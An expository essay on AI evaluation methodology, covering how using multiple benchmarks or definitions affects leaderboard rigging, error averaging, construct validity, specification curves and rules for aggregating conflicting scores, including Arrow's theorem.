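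Using several definitions can also show how much of a dispute is about words. Suppose two researchers disagree about whether a model can reason. Each writes down a definition, and both predict the model's score under each one. If their predictions differ, they disagree about the model, and tests can show who is right. If their predictions match and they still disagree, they disagree only about what to call "reasoning", which no score can settle. The argument between Lawsen and Shojaee's team was partly about what to call "reasoning", because models could write a program that solved a puzzle but couldn't list all the moves themselves.

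Raising several scores without having the capability is also harder than raising one. For example, a chatbot can't succeed by refusing everything if the evaluator also counts the harmless requests it declines. Extra measures also increase the effort needed to cheat deliberately, by an amount that depends on how the evaluator combines them. In *How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?*, Gordienko, Schollmeyer and colleagues (2026) calculated how many of a benchmark's tasks a developer would have to train on to bring a given model to the top of the leaderboard. They assumed this training would put the model first on those tasks and leave its other scores unchanged.

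| Benchmark | Tasks | Needed if the leaderboard averages scores | Needed if it uses the mean win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| BIG-Bench Hard | 24 | 13 | 22 |
| MMLU | 57 | 16 | 44.5 |

These are medians over all the models on each leaderboard. The mean win rate is the share of competitors that a model beats on a task, averaged over all tasks. It is probably harder to manipulate because the leading models already beat nearly every other model on most tasks, so a cheating developer can't gain enough on a few tasks to offset weakness on the rest.

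The tasks in these benchmarks aren't rival definitions, and the assumption that other scores stay the same is doubtful. When Sun and colleagues trained models on one measure of faithfulness, the other measures often changed as well. If several tests share a format, a developer might raise the scores on all of them by training on that format, so ten such tests could offer much less protection than ten independent ones.

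### The case for one benchmark

If every developer reports results on the same test each year, anyone can compare models and track progress. Salaudeen and colleagues credit shared benchmarks, such as the image-recognition test ImageNet, with giving universities and companies a common measure of progress. If developers can choose from ten definitions, each can publish results for only the three on which its model scores best.

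Developers also have an incentive to game a shared benchmark. In *The Benchmark Trap*, Branford and Kraft (2026) quote Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, as saying that the results for its Llama 4 models "were fudged a little bit", with different models used for different benchmarks. They also criticise OpenAI for funding FrontierMath and hiding its partnership with the benchmark's creator, Epoch AI, until it released its o3 model. Adding more benchmarks wouldn't necessarily have prevented either problem. A longer list of tests makes it more tempting to use a different model for each one, so the remedy for that problem is to require one fixed version of the model to take them all.

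A more persuasive argument for a single benchmark is that one test may predict what a particular decision depends on. Burden (2024), in *Evaluating AI Evaluation*, argues that people evaluate AI systems mainly to predict how the systems will perform outside the test. *Beyond Static Leaderboards* (2026) applies the same idea to rankings, proposing to judge them by how well they match the models' order on new tasks. A hospital that wants a model to summarize patients' notes, for example, needs to know how often the summaries contradict the notes. If one test predicts that rate accurately, the hospital can ignore other definitions of truthfulness.

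But the hospital has to know which test predicts the capability it needs. According to *Deployment-complete benchmarking* (Mansouri and Arai, 2026), a score is enough to settle a decision only if all candidates with the same score call for the same action. If two models both score 80 but only one is safe to deploy, the evaluator can't tell them apart from that score and needs another measurement.

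Mansouri and Arai illustrate this with a database of materials. The benchmark was a material's predicted formation energy (the energy change when it forms), but the decision depended on its band gap, which affects how it conducts electricity. Decisions based on the benchmark alone were wrong for 20.3% of the materials. A second policy used the benchmark only where it seemed sufficient and looked up the band gap otherwise, which reduced the errors to 0.128%. However, the benchmark seemed sufficient for only 2.46% of the materials, so nearly all of the improvement came from looking up the band gap. The result therefore supports choosing the right measure at least as much as using several measures.

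### When a second measure is worth its cost

A second measure can correlate with success and still tell the evaluator nothing new. *Endpoint-Conditioned Process Value* (2026) gives a formula for what a score adds when the evaluator already knows whether an AI agent completed its task and how much the attempt cost:

Δ(*S*) = *m*(*E* | *T*, *C*, *S*) − *m*(*E* | *T*, *C*)

Here *E* is a later consequence, *T* is the outcome of the task, *C* is the cost and *S* is the new score. The function *m* measures how well the information after the bar predicts *E*. For a coding agent, *E* might be whether its code causes a fault within six months, and *S* a reviewer's rating of how tidy the code is. Tidy code may have fewer faults only because agents that write tidy code also pass more tests. If tidiness doesn't help predict faults once the evaluator knows the test results and the cost, Δ(*S*) is zero.

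Extra measures often add little to a ranking. In Zhu's study, several factors predicted economic benchmarks only modestly better than one general index did, and only with linear methods. In *Balance of Benchmarks*, Lin and Lin (2026) collected scores that developers had published on 148 benchmarks. They ranked models using ten selected benchmarks, then using all the eligible ones, and compared both rankings with held-out results. The average correlation was 0.804 with the ten benchmarks and 0.839 with the larger set, so the ten already contained most of the useful information. The benchmarks mostly tested different abilities, so several definitions of one ability might add even less.

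A high correlation between two tests can hide a disagreement about one model. If the tests rank 19 of 20 models alike, the second adds little information about those 19, but it could change a company's decision if the company is about to buy the twentieth. Agreement may also disappear when developers start training for one of the tests, so past correlations are a weak reason to stop running the other.

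Evaluation costs vary widely. For *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025), Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues spent about $40,000 testing nine models on nine AI agent benchmarks. The Hugging Face article *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026) estimates that running each test eight times would have cost roughly $320,000. *EarlyEval* (2026) reports that running a leading model once through a single coding benchmark can cost more than $2,200.

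According to Hugging Face, researchers have cut the computation for tests with fixed questions by a factor of 100 to 200 while keeping nearly the same ranking, but by a factor of only 2 to 3.5 for agent tests. Evaluators can often apply a new definition by rescoring saved answers, as Young did, which takes little computation. Saving computation is therefore a good reason to limit new agent tests but a poor reason to avoid rescoring saved answers.

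The value of a second test depends on the cost of a mistake. If a $10,000 test lowers the chance of choosing the wrong model from 20% to 10%, it pays for itself when a wrong choice costs more than $100,000. In Mansouri and Arai's example, the extra measurement was worthwhile if it cost less than 20.7% of the cost of a wrong decision. The stakes can be much higher for dangerous capabilities. *Rising Cost of Evaluations, Falling Cost of Intelligence*, published by the research organisation FAR.AI, estimates that thorough and timely evaluation of new capabilities may cost millions of dollars a year. It also warns that the same capabilities soon become much cheaper to use, so skipping the tests leaves people less prepared.

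### What averaging can and cannot fix

Averaging several measures reduces error if they target the same capability and their errors are independent. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* explains that each score combines a signal about the capability with errors from the particular questions and circumstances. An average keeps the shared signal while some of the errors cancel out.

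Suppose each of *k* measures has an error with standard deviation *σ*, and the errors of any two measures have a correlation of *r*. The error of their average then has a standard deviation of

*σ* √((1 + (*k* − 1)*r*) / *k*)

If *σ* is 10 points, this gives:

| Number of measures | Independent errors (*r* = 0) | *r* = 0.2 | *r* = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.0 | 10.0 | 10.0 |
| 4 | 5.0 | 6.3 | 7.9 |
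| 16 | 2.5 | 5.0 | 7.3 |
| 100 | 1.0 | 4.6 | 7.1 |

If the measures' errors have a correlation of 0.5, going from 4 measures to 100 barely helps. Errors can be correlated because the tests use the same AI judge or format, or because the answers to several tests have leaked into the training data.

Averaging measures that target different things can lose information. For example, three chatbots that behave differently can all average about 50 across two measures, declining harmful requests and answering harmless ones. A chatbot that refuses every request scores 100 on the first and 0 on the second, one that refuses nothing scores 0 and 100, and one that refuses half of all requests at random scores about 50 on both.

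*Safety Under Scaffolding* (Gringras, 2026) tested six leading models on four safety benchmarks, covering bias, truthfulness, sycophancy and needless refusals. Gringras estimated the reliability of a single combined score at 0.251, with a 95% confidence interval from 0 to 0.879. A reliability of 0 means that the differences between models' scores are all error, and 1 means that they all reflect consistent differences between the models. The combined score might therefore be useless or quite good, and Gringras concludes that nobody should base a deployment decision on it alone.

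Gringras also found that an average can hide opposite changes. One set-up split each question into parts for several copies of the model to answer, often dropping the multiple-choice options. On the sycophancy benchmark, this made Claude Opus 4.6 look worse by 16.8 percentage points and Llama 4 look better by 18.8.

An equal-weight average also gives more influence to whatever researchers have tested most often. When Lin and Lin added copies of existing benchmarks to their collection, models moved by an average of 1.95 places in the ranking, compared with only 0.63 places when benchmarks with similar descriptions had less weight. Both shifts are small in a list of 354 model configurations. Weighting by description can also miss shared errors, because two tests with different descriptions may rely on the same judge.

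### Whether measures need a theory

An evaluator has to decide which measures belong together before combining them. Freiesleben argues that this requires a theory of how capabilities are related, and gives the example of the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory of human abilities, which groups narrow tasks under broad capabilities such as reasoning and places a general factor above those.

The evaluator builds a test for each task that the theory assigns to reasoning. Independent tests of the same task should agree. The evaluator then combines the task scores using the theory's weights and checks whether the result relates to other capabilities as predicted. Two evaluators with different theories therefore have different concepts of reasoning, even if they use some of the same tests.

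The scores may conflict with the theory. Some studies suggest, for instance, that language models reason very well but have poor working memory, although the theory connects the two. Either the tests are faulty or the theory doesn't fit language models, and we can't tell which from the scores. Freiesleben would usually suspect the tests first, because benchmark design is still immature. But if evaluators keep revising tests until the results fit a theory of human minds, they may miss real differences between models and people.

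Freiesleben rejects the causal and inferential accounts of validity as a foundation for this work. *The concept of validity*, by Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden, gives the causal account, which would require proof that reasoning exists inside a language model and causes its scores. Defining "reasoning" as just the model's behaviour would avoid this requirement but give up the causal part of the account, because a model's behaviour on one task doesn't cause its behaviour on another.

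Defenders have a better reply, which is that a lack of evidence for reasoning in a model is a reason to withhold judgment about a test, not to accept a weaker standard of validity. Correlations can also fit a theory for the wrong reason, such as a shared format. Training a model on one measure and checking the others provides some causal evidence without requiring anyone to find "reasoning" inside the model. Freiesleben accepts that a good fit with the theory doesn't prove a cause, but thinks it still gives some justification for using words like "reasoning".

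The inferential account treats validation as an argument. In *Validating the Interpretations and Uses of Test Scores*, Kane asks the evaluator to set out every inference and assumption that leads from the answers to the claim, then judge how plausible they are. Freiesleben objects that this account does too little to define "reasoning" and mixes measurement with the ethical and practical effects of using a test.

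Defenders can reply that the argument may include a theory, which would supply the missing meaning. Freiesleben acknowledges that Kane already says claims about theoretical concepts usually need one, so the two accounts may complement each other. Narrower claims may not need a theory of capabilities. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025), which Freiesleben wrote with Sebastian Zezulka, applies the inferential approach to benchmarks that measure predictive performance, such as the accuracy of weather forecasts. For these benchmarks, an evaluator mainly has to show that the test data resemble the cases the model will face.

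How much theory an evaluator needs depends on the claim. A company that tests a chatbot on a representative sample of its own customers' questions can predict how well the chatbot will answer similar ones without any theory of reasoning, and one benchmark may be enough for this. If the company advertises the chatbot as good at reasoning, it needs to explain why those questions measure reasoning and what else the claim implies, and one benchmark is unlikely to be enough to support that claim.

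### Choosing a definition after seeing the results

Testing several definitions gives an evaluator more chances to find a misleading result. Suppose two models are equally good, and an evaluator compares them under ten definitions with independent errors. If each comparison has a 5% chance of producing a "significant" difference, the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.95<sup>10</sup>, or about 40%. The chance that at least one shows the evaluator's preferred model ahead is about 22%. An evaluator who publishes only that result can present a chance difference as evidence that the model is better. This risk grows as AI makes new measures easier to produce.

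The evaluator may do this without intending to mislead. After a disappointing result, it is natural to look for flaws in the test, and most tests have some. A favourable result is less likely to prompt the same search.

Gringras used an AI judge to identify refusals. Searching for keywords instead would have created, reversed or exaggerated four of the study's five exploratory findings. Gringras had registered the main study's plan in advance. This limits the freedom to choose between such methods, because readers can compare the plan with the published analysis.

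Choosing tests before anyone sees the results prevents a developer from picking the most flattering ones, and this works equally well for one definition or ten. Supporters of a single benchmark can fairly say that their approach is simpler, because an evaluator using ten definitions also has to publish the results for all ten. But a developer that has already run ten benchmarks privately can still choose the most flattering as its single test.

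### Specification curves

Social scientists use specification curves to show how far a result depends on such choices. They list the defensible options at each step, such as which measure, cases and statistical method to use, then run the reasonable combinations and plot the results from lowest to highest. Marks below the curve show which options produced each result, so readers can see whether the conclusion holds throughout and which choices change it.

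In *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths*, Miao, Pritchard and Zou (2026) made such a curve for the question of whether immigration reduces public support for the welfare state. Human researchers had already analysed the same survey data and reached opposite conclusions, often in line with their own views on immigration. Miao and colleagues gave AI agents favourable, hostile or neutral views and had them try thousands of analyses. An AI reviewer found no major errors in 4,392 of the analyses. About 71% of those indicated that immigration reduces support, and most of the rest indicated the opposite.

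The measure of immigration mattered most. Some analyses used the stock of immigrants, meaning those already living in a country, while others used the flow of new arrivals. With other choices equal, using stocks cut the odds of a positive effect to about a ninth, while using flows multiplied them by 5.3. Switching the measure could therefore reverse the conclusion, but didn't always, because the sign also depended on other choices. Agents with favourable views were more likely to use flows and less likely to use stocks.

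Miao and colleagues also measured how unusual a published result is using an m-value, the probability that a defensible analysis of the same data would give a result at least as extreme. If researchers published typical analyses, 5% of their results would have an m-value below 0.05, but 13.5% of the human results did. Miao and colleagues see this as a sign of selective reporting. Part of the excess may instead come from differences in method, since about a fifth of the human analyses used methods that the agents never tried.

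Evaluators can use the same approach to compare two AI models. They can combine each definition with different judges, question formats and settings, then plot model A's lead over model B for every combination. Gringras used 18 combinations in the study's main curve and 384 in a broader one. Such a curve can show that a result depends on a detail nobody thought important, such as how the analysis treats answers a program can't read. Unlike researchers who work with an old survey, AI evaluators can also check a surprising result on new questions.

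The share of combinations that favour A depends on which combinations the evaluator lists, so it is not the probability that A is better. Ten near-copies of one definition, for example, would count ten times. Different definitions may also answer different questions. A long-settled immigrant population could affect public opinion differently from a sudden rise in arrivals, so results based on the stock of immigrants and results based on the flow could both be right. Similarly, a single curve for truthfulness would mix knowledge with honesty. Evaluators can avoid this by drawing a separate curve for each definition and varying only the judge, format and settings within it.

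### Making a decision from conflicting scores

Suppose model X scores 90 on one measure and 40 on another, while model Y scores 60 and 65. The evaluator can publish both scores for each model, which is called a profile. Readers can then judge the models by their own priorities, but someone who has to buy one still needs a rule for choosing between them.

Dominance is the least controversial rule. It eliminates any model that another model matches or beats on every measure and beats on at least one. A third model with scores of 55 and 60 would drop out because Y beats it on both. Dominance can't choose between X and Y, since each leads on one measure, so the evaluator needs a rule that involves a value judgment:

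| Rule | X | Y | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average with equal weights | 65 | 62.5 | X |
| Average with weights of 0.4 and 0.6 | 60 | 63 | Y |
| Lowest score | 40 | 60 | Y |

The weights should come from the intended use. If the scores are success rates on two kinds of request, and 40% of a company's requests are of the first kind, then X would handle 60% of all requests correctly and Y 63%. The company doesn't need exact weights, because X has the higher weighted score whenever the first measure gets more than about 45% of the weight, and Y does whenever it gets less. If one kind of failure is more harmful, its measure should have more weight than its share of the requests.

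The lowest-score rule suits cases where the weakest point determines the outcome, as when attackers can choose which weakness to exploit. But it leaves out every other score, so a model that scored 41 on both measures would beat X.

Both rules assume that a point means the same on each measure. Suppose every model scores between 30 and 70 on the second measure, and the evaluator rescales that range to 0–100. X's 40 becomes 25 and Y's 65 becomes 87.5. With equal weights, Y now wins by about 74 to 58, because rescaling a measure has the same effect as changing its weight.

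The evaluator also has to allow for chance. If each test has 100 questions and the errors are independent, the standard error of X's 2.5-point lead under equal weights is about 4.5 points, so the data don't show which model has the higher average. Adding questions may then help more than debating the weights.

Where scores aren't comparable, the evaluator can let each measure vote. This has problems of its own, as Gordienko, Jansen and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Arrow*, show with three models on a test of formal logic:

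| Measure | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | GPT-4 | Qwen1.5 | GPT-3.5 |
| Speed | Qwen1.5 | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
| Short answers | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | Qwen1.5 |

GPT-4 beats Qwen1.5 on two of the three measures, Qwen1.5 beats GPT-3.5 on two, and GPT-3.5 beats GPT-4 on two, so majority voting ranks them in a cycle. Gordienko and colleagues found such cycles in 51 of MMLU's 57 subjects. Averaging each model's ranks avoids cycles, but adding another model can reverse the order of two existing ones. In one subject, adding Llama-2, the least accurate model in the comparison, moved GPT-3.5 above Claude 3 Opus.

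Arrow's theorem, a result in the theory of voting from 1950, shows that no method based only on rankings avoids every such problem. With three or more models and at least two measures, no method can do all of the following for every possible set of rankings:

- produce a consistent overall ranking
- put A above B whenever every measure does
- compare A with B without regard to other models
- prevent any one measure from always deciding the result

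The theorem covers every possible set of rankings, but real ones may be more orderly. For example, the models might line up from small and fast to large and accurate, with each measure ranking models lower the further they are, in either direction, from its own best point on that line. Majority voting then gives a consistent ranking. Gordienko and colleagues tried 3,486 combinations of models and measures and found this kind of pattern across all 57 subjects in 1,426 of them. An evaluator can check for such a pattern before using majority voting and publish the profile instead if it is missing.
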